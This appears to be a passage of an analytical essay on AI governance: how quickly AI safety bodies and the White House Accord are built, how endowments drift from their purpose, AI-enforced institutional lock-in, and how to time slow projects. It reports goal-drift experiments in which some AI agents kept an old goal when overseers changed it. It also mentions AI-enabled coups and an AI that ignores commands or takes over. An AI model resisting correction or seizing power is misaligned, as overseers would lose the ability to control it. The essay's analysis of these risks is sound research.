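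None of these tests would show that the loop can sustain itself, because AI could speed up research once and then have no further effect. Suppose c and b are both 1 and algorithmic efficiency normally triples each year. If AI doubled research input once, efficiency would at first grow at twice its old rate, but a year later it would grow at only 1.2 times that rate because the remaining discoveries would be harder. If Anthropic were still improving its models at twice the old rate in late 2027, its research input would probably have kept growing faster than before.

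Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how much they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI for research. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether extra research comes from better AI or from running more of it. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of computing devoted to AI coding could have produced a large speed-up even if its models had not improved. OpenAI can't repeat that increase many times, because the share can't exceed 100%.

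## How long institutions take to build and how long they keep their purpose

A regulator can respond to a burst of AI progress only if it already exists and its staff know what they are doing. Governments have recently set up AI bodies within months, but those bodies have needed longer to become competent and earn trust. How long they will keep to their purpose is harder to judge, because most of the evidence on durability comes from very different kinds of organisation.

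### Founding a body quickly

In April 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on advanced AI, with £100 million to spend. It turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that November, and the institute published its first test results in May 2024. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

The United States moved at a similar pace. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave federal agencies a long list of tasks with deadlines. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), the agencies finished on time every task due within 270 days. By then the new US AI Safety Institute had issued its first technical guidelines for public comment, and a recruitment drive had brought more than 200 people into government. FedScoop's *Apple agrees to White House AI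 commitments* adds that some of the finished work was not yet public, so outsiders couldn't judge its quality.

The European Union took much longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but did not gain the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, until August 2026. The table compares these bodies with the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six AI companies, and with AI governance as a field of research.

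| Body or field | Start | Later milestone | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Signing, September 2026 | Deadline for hiring external auditors, December 2026 | 3 months |
| US AI Safety Institute | Biden's order, October 2023 | First draft guidelines, July 2024 | 9 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Announcement of the taskforce, April 2023 | First test results, May 2024 | 13 months |
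| EU powers over general-purpose models | Proposal of the AI Act, April 2021 | Power to enforce the rules, August 2026 | 5 years and 3 months |
| AI governance research | A handful of people, about 2016 | Hundreds of practitioners, 2026 | About 10 years |

Some of the milestones are more demanding than others. A company can hire an auditor in an afternoon, whereas the Commission can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

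The bodies that were set up quickly also belonged to older institutions. The US institute was part of a standards agency that Congress founded in 1901, and the British taskforce was part of a government department, so neither had to create its own legal status or payroll. Even the slow European process helped, because lawmakers were already negotiating the Commission's proposal when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, but lawmakers agreed on such rules about a year later. Existing institutions can therefore speed up the response to advanced AI even if nobody built them for that purpose.

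Governments can often undo quickly created measures just as quickly. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it, although the companies' voluntary commitments remained. Repealing the AI Act would need the agreement of the European Parliament and most member states. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2028 might reasonably prefer the executive order because it is quicker to issue, while someone who expects it in 2040 might prefer the law because it is harder to repeal.

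### From a signature to a trusted audit

The White House Accord shows how much work can remain after an institution is founded. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls that monitor a company's models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee. The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding and the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

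At a meeting on 3 December 2026, officials and the companies set dates for some of this. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls.
- By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for the controls. Each will also aim to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance.

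An auditor could therefore start work a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. If six auditors use six methods, their reports may not show which company is safest. A government report on AI's risks and opportunities is due at about the same time. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) says that a new federal task force, announced on 4 October, has 120 days to produce it, which makes it due at the beginning of February.

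METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic. An auditor hired on 31 December who needed the same time would finish in mid-March. Readers who couldn't see METR's key evidence could at least rely on the reputation it had built over several years, but a new auditor would not have one.

Trust can also determine what a body can do. The British institute had no legal power to demand access to models in 2024, so it could test them only because companies agreed.

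Expertise takes even longer to build than an organisation. The US institute could appoint Paul Christiano as its head of AI safety in 2024 because he had already worked on the subject for years. The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which opened in 2005 and closed in 2024, did much of the early research on AI governance. By then its former staff were working in many other places, so the field continued, and no single university could shut it down.

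### How long organisations survive

The best data on survival come from companies. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp et al., 2015) studied more than 25,000 companies listed in North America between 1950 and 2009. The companies' half-life, the time it takes for half of a group to disappear, was about a decade. The risk hardly changed with age, so a company that had lasted fifty years was about as likely to disappear in the next year as one that had lasted five. If the same is true of charities, a new one won't become any safer by surviving its early years.

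The estimated half-life of a company depends on how researchers treat companies that still exist. When Daepp and colleagues looked only at companies that had both appeared and disappeared during the study period, the half-life was seven years. Including the survivors lowered the estimated risk of disappearing to about 5.6% a year, which implies a half-life of twelve years.

A company's risk of dying also depends on what counts as death. Mergers and acquisitions caused 45% of the disappearances, while bankruptcy and liquidation together caused only 8%. Counting only bankruptcy and liquidation would cut the risk to under 0.5% a year. That figure is too low, because many struggling companies find a buyer before they go bankrupt, but the definition can change the estimate more than tenfold. The definition matters for a safety institute too. If a ministry absorbed it, the institute might gain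 power over AI companies or lose its purpose within a year, and a count of closures would treat both outcomes alike.

American non-profits seem only slightly more durable than listed companies. About 4% close each year, and at that rate fewer than 2% would survive a century.

### What very old organisations can teach

Long Now began a formal study of very old organisations in 2019. Its early research found that the vast majority were in alcohol, food and hospitality, and that more were in Japan than anywhere else. Alexander Rose, in *How to Create an Institution That Lasts 10,000 Years*, estimates that about a third of companies more than 500 years old make wine, beer or sake.

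A list of survivors can't show that brewing makes an organisation last, because it leaves out the organisations that failed. Ignoring those failures is called survivorship bias. Suppose people founded 10,000 breweries and 100 research institutes in 1526, and each had a 1% chance of closing every year. About 66 breweries and perhaps one institute would be left today. Almost all the survivors would be breweries, even though the two kinds of organisation were equally durable.

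Breweries may really be more durable, but a charity could hardly copy what makes them last. Drinkers pay for the beer and go elsewhere if it gets worse, whereas the people who would benefit from an AI safety institute in 2100 can neither pay for it now nor complain if it drifts from its purpose. The institute also has to keep that purpose to succeed. It would fail if it switched to promoting AI sales, even though a brewery that switches to whisky still counts as a survivor.

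Participants in a 2019 Long Now Foundation workshop reached a similar view of the most famous cases. Rose told them that the Catholic Church and a Japanese temple builder offer some of the least transferable lessons, because their success depended on circumstances that will never recur. Katherine Fulton, a board member who has helped foundations pass from one generation to the next, thought such handovers were among the most critical moments for any organisation that hopes to last more than a decade or two. She said much depends on the governing systems the founders set up at the start.

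Universities are closer to what a donor might want to build. Higher Education Strategy Associates' *Uniquely Universal* cites a count by Clark Kerr, a former president of the University of California. He counted 75 Western institutions that date from before 1520 and survive intact, and 60 of them are universities. But this count, too, leaves out the institutions that failed. The number of universities in Europe fell from 153 in 1789 to 83 in 1815, during the French Revolution and the Napoleonic wars, a net loss of about 2.3% a year. Someone who judged their safety by the quiet decades before 1789 would have greatly underestimated the risk.

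In *Deep-time organizations*, Hanusch and Biermann (2020) studied twelve long-lived organisations to find what they had in common, and drew out twelve design principles. The organisations came from different sectors and included Sweden's central bank, the Freemasons and the Imperial House of Japan. Each was chosen as the oldest in its field, according to Jehn's summary of the study for the Effective Altruism Forum. Most had a narrow purpose, support from powerful people, close ties to a state and some kind of monopoly. For example, a government loan saved Hamburg's fire insurer after a great fire nearly bankrupted it.

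Without a comparison group of organisations that did not survive, nobody can tell whether these features helped. England's monasteries also had a clear purpose, rich patrons and close ties to the state, and Henry VIII closed hundreds of them within a few years. Hanusch and Biermann describe their principles as initial and in need of support from further research. A useful next study would cover every organisation founded in one field and one decade, and compare those that survived with those that did not.

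### Whether a fund could lose less than 2% a year

An institution can last for centuries but abandon its purpose early on. MacAskill and his readers argued about this risk in the comments on his essay asking whether the present is the most influential time in history. If it isn't, people who care about the distant future may do more good by investing their money for later generations to spend. MacAskill reasoned that a small donor could earn at least 2% a year, and that the chance of losing the fund in any year should be lower than 2%. He concluded that waiting would do more good on average, as long as later opportunities were as good as today's.

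One commenter was surprised that MacAskill seemed to worry mainly about confiscation, and thought the real difficulty was building an institution that would keep acceptable values for a century. MacAskill replied that he had meant his 2% to include harmful value drift. The commenter objected that no group with a mission beyond its members' own interests had ever done so well. Limited data suggested that individuals drifted from their values at a rate of 11% a year in one group and 18% in another. Charities with clear founding values seemed to keep them for perhaps a decade after their founders left, and very few religious institutions seemed to keep the same core values for a hundred years.

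MacAskill thought a careful donor could do better by choosing precise values, such as those of classical utilitarianism, which are easier to write into a constitution and to recognise in a successor. The donor could also spread the money among several countries and people, and trustees could take great care in choosing the next trustees. The commenter answered that religious groups with written creeds and planned successions were already among the examples of failure. To reach MacAskill's figure, a fund would have to reduce drift about tenfold, which the commenter thought unlikely but not implausible.

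Another participant suggested that "do the most good" might prove as stable as "maximise profits", a goal that companies have kept for centuries. The commenter saw an important difference, which is that shareholders who want the money will push a company back towards profit if it neglects it for a while, but nobody has a comparable personal interest in returning a charity to impartial altruism.

The table shows how much depends on the yearly rate of loss. It assumes that the rate never changes.

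| Yearly loss | Where the figure comes from | Left after 10 years | Left after 25 years | Left after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Trammell's guess for institutions designed to last | 95% | 88% | 61% |
| 2% | MacAskill's upper limit | 82% | 60% | 13% |
| 4% | Closures of US non-profits | 66% | 36% | 1.7% |
| 5.6% | Disappearances of listed companies | 56% | 23% | 0.3% |
| 10% | Rough rate of drift among individuals | 35% | 7% | 0.003% |

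Michael Dickens's *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* reports Trammell's guess of 0.5% a year for institutions with well-defined values that explicitly aimed to last. Trammell based it on what he called a cursory look at foundations and other institutions of the past thousand years. Dickens found the same rate for nations ceasing to exist. He put the risk of a government seizing everything much lower, at about 0.05% a year, because only Russia and China, of 23 major countries, did so between 1900 and 2018.

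A reader objected that nations and churches have often survived by changing their values completely. The Catholic Church today promotes different things from the Church of the eleventh century. If so, 0.5% is closer to the lowest plausible rate of drift than to a typical one. Dickens's rough figure of 10% a year for individuals is probably too high for a fund, because people who change their minds can simply stop giving, while trustees have legal duties. A reasonable guess would be 1–4% a year, but a fund's chance of keeping its purpose for a century would be 37% at the lower rate and less than 2% at the higher one.

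High investment returns can make up for a high rate of loss, but only on average. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a later paper by MacAskill gives the example of a $1 fund that grows by 5% a year to $17,000 in 200 years. If the fund had a 2% chance of being lost each year, it would have a 1.8% chance of surviving to reach $17,000, so its average value would be about $300. A donor with one fund would almost certainly end up with nothing. Many donors with separate funds could together hope to get close to the average, provided the funds didn't all fail at once.

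### When endowments fail together

Trammell and the pseudonymous writer Gwern disagree about how much we can learn from past failures. Their exchange, *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?*, concerns waqfs, Islamic charitable endowments that the law required to be perpetual. People founded a great many, but very few survive. Gwern takes this as strong evidence against plans for a fund that lasts centuries.

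Trammell replies that the failures were not independent. If a conquest that wipes out every waqf in a region comes once every 200 years on average, a single waqf has a 0.7% chance of lasting a thousand years. A billion waqfs in that region would all disappear together, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the chance was less than one in a billion. Gwern answers that the waqfs had separate managers, tasks and endowments, so their failure rate fairly measures how durable they were.

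Trammell is right that the number of failures exaggerates the evidence, but this shouldn't reassure a donor much, since a conquest would destroy a new fund too. Very old failures are also poor evidence about shorter periods. Even if 10,000 Roman endowments had each faced a risk of only 0.5% a year, we would expect fewer than one to survive after 1,900 years, so we can't infer from their disappearance whether a fund founded today would last until 2126.

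A fund can also survive every danger and still achieve little. Gwern gives the example of the estate of the American businessman Wellington R. Burt. Its trustees turned the equivalent of about $400 million into about $100 million over almost a century of investing, even though the economy grew enormously and nothing was confiscated.

### Foundations after their founders

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, was more hopeful. Its report *Investing to Give* compares giving $1 million at once with investing it for ten years first, and estimates that waiting would do nine times as much good on average. Of the three main factors in the estimate, the persistence of funds and values had the least influence on the result. The report argues that a well-designed fund could avoid most drift, for example if it were legally required to give its money to charities.

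That finding depends mostly on the ten-year period. After ten years, a loss of 0.5% a year leaves 95% of the money and a loss of 2% leaves 82%. That gap is small compared with the benefit of better knowledge, which some of the experts Founders Pledge surveyed thought might make later giving more than ten times as effective. Over a century, drift could outweigh most other factors. The legal obligation to give to charity also offers limited protection, because trustees could move all of a fund's money from AI safety to opera and still meet it.

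Founders Pledge later launched a Patient Philanthropy Fund, as its *Maximize Your Impact This Giving Season* explains. The fund's early years can't settle the argument about annual risk, because a fund has a 98% chance of getting through five years unharmed if the risk is 0.5% a year and a 90% chance if it is 2%.

Galle (2021), in *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead*, provides some of the few systematic data on what happens to foundations after their founders die. He combined records of foundation donors with a large archive of tax returns. As soon as a foundation's last living donor died, its administrative costs rose by about 12% relative to its grants, and the share of its assets that it paid out each year fell by about 7%. Because the timing of a death is largely random, Galle concludes that losing the donor's supervision caused these changes. He thinks the managers began to run the foundation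 for their own comfort and security.

These changes are modest. A foundation that had paid out 6% of its assets a year would now pay out about 5.6%. A patient donor might approve of the slower spending, but not of the higher costs. The study doesn't measure whether the grants still served the founder's purpose, which is the main concern about value drift.

The evidence on how long institutions keep their purpose comes mainly from disputed cases. Philanthropy Daily, which argues for respecting donors' wishes, maintains that the Ford and MacArthur foundations, the Carnegie Corporation and the Pew Charitable Trusts have all moved away from their founders' ideals. The Heritage Foundation's *Lots of Money, Little Return* sides with the Robertson family, who sued Princeton University over a gift meant to prepare students for government service. Princeton had spent more than $13 million of it on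 a building that also housed the sociology department, and told the court that the foundation holding the gift had an "evolving mission". The two sides settled in 2008.

Critics chose these cases because they looked like betrayals, so the cases show that drift happens but not how often. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations' Longevity Should Be Valued*, which defends permanent foundations, admits that no research definitively answers whether old ones drift from their original purpose. Researchers could start to answer this by drawing a random sample of foundations from old tax records and having readers compare each foundation's founding documents with its recent grants, with its name hidden.

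Those readers would also have to decide which changes were bad. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to grow for 200 years. By 1990 Boston's fund held $5 million and Philadelphia's held $2.3 million. Franklin had wanted the money to provide loans for apprentices starting their own businesses. MacAskill cites this purpose as too closely tied to the conditions of its time. Trustees who followed such instructions exactly could waste a fortune, and MacAskill accepts that later trustees often understand better than the founders what the right thing to do is.

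If an institution has to finish its work by 2035, taking too long to build is a greater threat than losing its purpose. Suppose it is founded in January 2027 and has a 2% chance each year of losing its purpose. It then has an 85% chance of still serving that purpose eight years later. But if it takes five years to become competent, it will have only three useful years, compared with seven if it takes one. Over a century, a five-year delay takes up only a twentieth of the time, while the same 2% yearly risk leaves a 13% chance that the purpose survives to the end, unless AI makes it much easier to hold trustees to their instructions.

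## Whether what is built now would still matter afterwards

A law passed now could still be very valuable after transformative AI arrives, because AI could enforce the founders' wishes more faithfully than human trustees ever have. People who use AI forecasts to judge slow projects often count any institution as worthless after that point.

Suppose that in 2027 a university receives a $1 billion endowment for teaching and research, and a country adds a rule to its constitution that nobody may use armed robots or surveillance AI against people inside the country unless the head of government, a court and a committee of legislators all agree. Transformative AI could lead to four outcomes for either the endowment or the rule.

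| Outcome | The endowment | The command rule |
|---|---|---|
| It ends | A government or an AI seizes the money, or nobody survives to spend it | A leader with loyal AI forces ignores it |
| It becomes redundant | AI teaches and does research so cheaply that the university no longer needs the money | A world body controls all such systems, so a national rule adds nothing |
| It carries on much as before | Students still want human teachers, and the income pays them | Courts enforce it as they enforce limits on the army today |
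| It becomes far more durable and influential | Returns soar, and AI trustees keep to the founders' purpose for centuries | Developers build it into every system, and later treaties copy it |

Institutions could carry on much as before if AI has less effect than its builders expect. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) includes this as one possible outcome after AGI, in which bottlenecks slow progress, competitors catch up, and today's governments cope without much difficulty.

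### How AI could keep an institution to its purpose

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They don't argue that people will or should build such institutions.

They begin with the reasons why governments have not lasted:

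- Leaders age and die, and their successors want different things.
- Outsiders invade. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years.
- New technology favours new values, as when the printing press helped Protestantism to spread.
- Soldiers and officials rebel, or stand aside while others do.

Leaders' deaths may threaten an institution less than they seem to. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which suggests that without ageing the average dictator would have held power for only four more years. An institution therefore needs protection from other dangers too. If AI systems that shared its goal did the work of its soldiers and officials, it would not depend on people who might change sides.

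The next step is to store the institution's goal. Writing preserves only a little of what its writers thought, and nobody can now ask the people who wrote the Bible about a new technology. Founders could instead spend months discussing hard cases with an AI and then store the whole system. A trustee in 2127 who wondered whether "teaching" included AI tutors could ask it what the university's donors would have wanted.

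Computers can keep such a system intact by storing several copies and correcting any that disagree with the majority. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of corruption between checks. With three copies, the chance that the majority is wrong is about 0.03%, and with eleven it is less than one in a billion. Copies in different places also protect against accidents. If each site had a one-in-a-thousand chance of destruction each day, and engineers always rebuilt it by the next day, the chance that five sites would all fail on the same day even once in a billion years would be about 0.04%. This assumes that the failures are independent, but one conqueror could destroy all the sites, as with the Islamic endowments that Trammell and Gwern discussed.

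An AI can change as it learns, even if it can be stored perfectly. A system that had ruled on requests to use armed robots for thirty years would have learned a lot, and its goals might have shifted. Finnveden and colleagues suggest running an unchanged copy for important decisions. The institution could brief several copies, give each the evidence in a different order, and let them debate the answer. It could also reset routine systems often and have fresh copies supervise any that must run for a long time.

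Some arguments might still lead the copies to irreconcilable conclusions. The institution could then choose a safe but inferior option and keep its AI away from the subject. At the extreme, it could halt progress in philosophy or technology. These methods depend little on the institution's goal, so they could preserve democracy, a religion or a ban on certain weapons.

Robin Hanson is unconvinced, and points out in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book, that cities and firms can outlive any person and still change their values, and that software "consistently rots" even though it is immortal. Finnveden and colleagues can reply that their argument relies on returning to an unchanged copy, which no city can do. But software often fails because the world around it has changed, and a judge from 2035 might misread a case in 2135 for the same reason.

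### What the argument assumes

Finnveden and colleagues are confident that goals could be stored and a dominant institution defended, but less confident that AI could be given the right goals and that those goals would stay stable. They know of no credible objection to total stability, though they can't rule out every source of drift. Leaving aside aliens, they think a society could probably stay stable for a trillion years.

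Their argument requires only a relatively easy version of alignment. The AI needs to be only about as capable as a human, and its makers can use slow and expensive methods if no competitor is racing them. If alignment fails, misaligned AI probably takes over, and both the endowment and the command rule end.

Experiments on existing models give mixed support to the idea that AI goals last. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits, then pressured them to cut emissions instead. All the models except the old GPT-4o-mini kept to their goal for 30 rounds. But when newer models took over after GPT-4o-mini had drifted from the goal, several continued to drift. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the experiments.

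An AI trustee would normally read its predecessors' decisions, so it could inherit their drift in the same way. A fresh copy avoids this only if its briefing omits the bad precedents. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and 30 rounds of simulated trading are weak evidence of how often a better system would drift in 30 years.

The other large assumption is that no stronger rival intervenes. Finnveden and colleagues imagine an institution with uncontested military and economic power, which could assign an AI to watch each person if it had to. They estimate that renting enough computing power for one human-level watcher cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times world output. A hundredfold fall in price would cut this to $7 trillion, which a much richer world could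 afford. Finnveden and colleagues think far less surveillance would probably be enough.

A university endowment will never have that kind of power, so it can last only if whoever does have it continues to protect property and honour old gifts. The command rule could become part of the dominant power's constitution. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the constitution of a world government could last for an extremely long time, because no other state would compete with it and AI could help preserve it.

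If rivals remain, competition may wear the rule away. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) studied this in a simulated economy of AI farmers with written constitutions. The farmers trade barley and hops to make beer, then divide the beer between giving it to people and expanding their own farms. After each round they revise their constitutions. Farmers whose constitutions only told them to share with people soon lost out to selfish ones. Those that also refused to trade with selfish partners lasted longer, but their sharing eventually collapsed too. The most successful constitution told farmers to share and to refuse selfish partners only while enough of the population did the same.

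The simulation lets every farmer read its partner's constitution, which governments can't do with one another's military AI, but it still gives a reason to keep the command rule narrow. A country that needed three approvals before answering a missile attack would soon drop the requirement. A rule about using force against its own residents puts it at much less of a disadvantage in a contest with other countries.

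### Early choices that last without total lock-in

An institution can affect the distant future even if nothing about it becomes permanent. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill looks for effects that could easily have gone another way, that last for a meaningful share of civilisation's future, and that make that future predictably better or worse. His example is whether the United States or China becomes dominant after superintelligence. Either country's system of government might change greatly over the following centuries, but the range of likely futures would still depend on which had become dominant.

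MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, meaning how widely the possibilities range from terrible to excellent, to fall by about a third this century. He thinks most of the fall will come from causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover, such as AI-enforced constitutions and treaties, rulers who never die, and the power to design the next generation's values. The figure is his own judgement, and he gives no calculation for it.

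MacAskill also describes how a short period of control could become a long one. A government that is secure for 10 years might use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 to secure 40 more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The process works only if the government gets better at surviving. If each stage carries a 10% risk of failure, the chance of completing five stages, or 310 years, is 59%, and the chance of completing ten is 35%. If the risk starts at 10% and halves at each later stage, the government has about an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely.

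If leaders decide in 2035 which rules their AI systems will enforce, people have to preserve a rule made in 2027 for only eight years without AI, and the leaders then have to choose it. With a 2% risk of being lost each year until then and a one-in-ten chance of being chosen, the rule would have about an 8.5% chance of being enforced by AI and lasting much longer. Without AI enforcement, the same yearly risk would leave it a 0.2% chance of surviving 310 years.

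MacAskill suggests that the framers of the US Constitution may turn out to have influenced the world after superintelligence. Their liberal values have lasted, in modified form, for more than two centuries, and could shape AI-enforced institutions if the United States reaches superintelligence first. But this example is chosen with hindsight, and France's constitution of 1791 lasted only about a year. A newer example is the character that companies give their AI models. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that only a few people at each leading company are responsible for this, and that their choices may set precedents for superintelligence.

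### Preserving the founders' mistakes

An AI that enforces a rule faithfully will also enforce any mistakes in it. Benjamin Franklin's trustees could at least depart from his instructions about apprentices. The people who write the command rule might list armed robots and surveillance but forget that an AI could freeze a protester's bank account, and an AI that enforced the rule strictly would allow it.

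Finnveden and colleagues accept that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe. To avoid this, they propose making an institution resist every source of change except those its founders endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes a way for the public to keep revising an AI's constitution. It treats the balance between fixed meaning and responsiveness as a basic problem of constitutional design.

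In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire after 20 years, or perhaps after AI has done a set amount of computation, unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, started under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* imagines a world convention adopting a constitution for one year while it negotiates the next one.

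An expiry date suits a treaty on asteroid mining better than it suits the command rule. If the rule lapsed during a crisis, whoever controlled the robots would gain most from not renewing it. A safer clause would require a review every few years but keep the old rule in force until a replacement passed.

The AI would also have to accept the amendment. When Menon and colleagues changed an agent's official goal partway through a test, the standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old one. An institution that trained its AI only to resist change could make this problem worse.

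Hanson adds that a central body strong enough to protect reflection and prevent lock-in could itself cause lock-in. This is a serious objection to a world government with a mandate to supervise moral progress. It is a weaker objection to the command rule, which divides power among three bodies and gives none of them authority over what people believe.

### Whether power would lie only with those who control AI

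A constitution restrains a president today partly because soldiers can refuse an unlawful order. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them alone. The constitution would still prohibit unlawful orders, but the AI systems would carry them out.

*The Enlightened Absolutists* considers three possible dictators: a company that controls the strongest AI, a government that controls it, and the AI itself. A command rule would not restrain an AI that ignores commands. It might restrain a company or a government, but companies are already writing the rules for their own systems. Allison Stanger, in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026), objects that a few private firms are doing this without asking citizens. Andy Hall argues in *Reason* (2026) that a company's document is not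 a real constitution if the company writes, interprets and enforces it.

The best reply is to build the rule into AI systems while several groups still have power. MacAskill's proposals in Forethought's essay include requiring AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, testing it thoroughly, and limiting even senior executives' access. Governments could also buy military AI from several suppliers and have more than one branch of government oversee it. A president who might lose the next election has a reason to accept such limits, because they would also bind a successor, but a president who already commands a loyal robot army has no such reason. A rule without inspectors or technical controls will probably fail when a leader most wants to break it.

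The endowment faces the same danger because it depends on property rights. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that money will persist because even great abundance is finite and people will need prices to allocate it. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, add that capital owners' share of income may rise greatly. Both points favour a university that owns shares over one that depends on fees from people who may lose their jobs.

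However, *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* compares old wealth to the estates of landowners, whom industrialists quickly overtook despite starting with much less. If the world's wealth grew fiftyfold and the endowment grew fivefold, the university would be richer, but its share of the world's wealth would fall to a tenth of what it had been. It could still easily hire cheap AI tutors, but would find it much harder to buy land or gain political influence.

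A commenter on the same essay asks why a powerful AI would keep human property rights at all. One answer, from AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), is that property rights are a stable way to coordinate. If AI systems also own things and trade with one another, they may avoid setting a precedent for seizure. This gives some hope for an endowment under many competing AI systems, but little protection against a single AI or ruler with no need to trade.

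### Rebuilding from the ground up

The economist Tyler Cowen said in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (Cowen, 2026), a talk at Google DeepMind, that people will have to rebuild "all human institutions", which he described as the most ambitious task humanity has ever undertaken. He mentioned a Washington think tank that was advertising for one person who would use AI agents to do the work of a whole think tank. He also expects universities to lose much of their status and fewer people to make careers as intellectuals.

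If Cowen is right, an endowment restricted to funding professorships and lecture halls could become redundant even as its investments grow. In 1990, the legal scholar Henry Hansmann examined the usual reasons for university endowments and doubted most of them, including fairness between generations (HistPhil, 2025). The fairness argument would be weaker still if future students were far richer than today's. Hansmann was most persuaded by the wish to perpetuate certain values and status. An endowment meant to protect open inquiry, for example, could still do so after lectures had disappeared, provided its deed let the trustees change their methods.

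Cowen's talk also has the best reply to the claim that earlier work will be wasted. He doubts that people today would rebuild well. He prefers the pre-war buildings of Buffalo, New York, to the car parks and banks that came later, and said he would "run away screaming" if Americans had to rewrite their constitution now. The current one is short and, slavery aside, "has lasted pretty well". Buffalo is weak evidence, because people tend to demolish the ugliest old buildings and keep the rest. But if new constitutions are likely to be worse, a good existing rule is more valuable, since the rebuilders can keep it.

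He also expects the rebuilding to take much longer than a year or two, because people are slow to change. Existing courts and legislatures would run the country in the meantime. Cowen predicts a long and messy contest over whether legitimate authority lies with governments or with AI, and a rule on who may command AI would bear directly on it.

### How much value might carry over

The chance of each outcome matters less than that chance multiplied by what the institution would achieve in that outcome. The table uses invented numbers and sets the value of carrying on as before at 1.

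| Outcome | Value | Chance for the endowment | Chance for the command rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It ends | 0 | 30% | 55% |
| It becomes redundant | 0 | 45% | 25% |
| It carries on much as before | 1 | 23% | 15% |
| It becomes far more durable and influential | 20 | 2% | 5% |
| **Average value** | | **0.63** | **1.15** |

The command rule is more likely to come to nothing, yet on average it is worth more than it would be if transformative AI never came. Nearly all of that value comes from the 5% chance of great influence, a probability that nobody can estimate well. If that probability were 2.5% and the rule ended in the other cases, its average value would fall to 0.65, about the same as the endowment's.

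Mistakes by the founders can lower the average value as much. Suppose that in one of those five percentage points the rule is flawed and does as much harm as a good rule would do good. Its average value then falls to 0.75. Spending a few years testing the wording and the amendment process could therefore be worth more than starting earlier, as long as the rule is in force before anyone has an army that will obey one person.

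## How to weigh a slow project against direct safety work

Lawyers who spend three years testing the wording of a constitutional rule are not doing direct safety work during that time. Toby Ord offered a way to think about such choices in a 2014 paper for the Global Priorities Project. He asked how the value of an hour's work against existential risk depends on when someone does it, and thought the right timing could plausibly make a tenfold difference.

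### When an hour of work achieves most

Ord's reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take and what would prevent it. Someone who began a decade of research on self-improving AI in 2014 might later have learned that policy work mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

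Four other considerations favour working early:

- **Course setting** means finding a better direction and switching to it. A movement that is training the wrong kind of specialist gains more from learning this in its second year than in its twentieth.
- **Self-improvement** means a lasting gain in ability that needs little upkeep, such as a degree or a change that makes an organisation less likely to collapse.
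- **Growth** means work that produces more workers or money later. Ord thought an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work, though a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or fall apart.
- **Serial depth** applies when each stage has to wait for the one before, as with the floors of a skyscraper. Ord was least sure of this one, because the business examples he knew of covered a couple of years at most.

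The case for growth depends heavily on when transformative AI arrives. An hour that grows by 20% a year becomes about a hundred hours after 25 years, but only 1.7 after three. When Ord wrote, the median expert in a survey of 174 gave roughly human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, and he expected most of the risk to be 25 to 35 years away. He advised people to put more effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth for the next decade, and to leave more of the research on specific risks until afterwards. That decade ended in 2024, so a shift towards direct work was already due on his own timetable, even without the shorter forecasts that followed.

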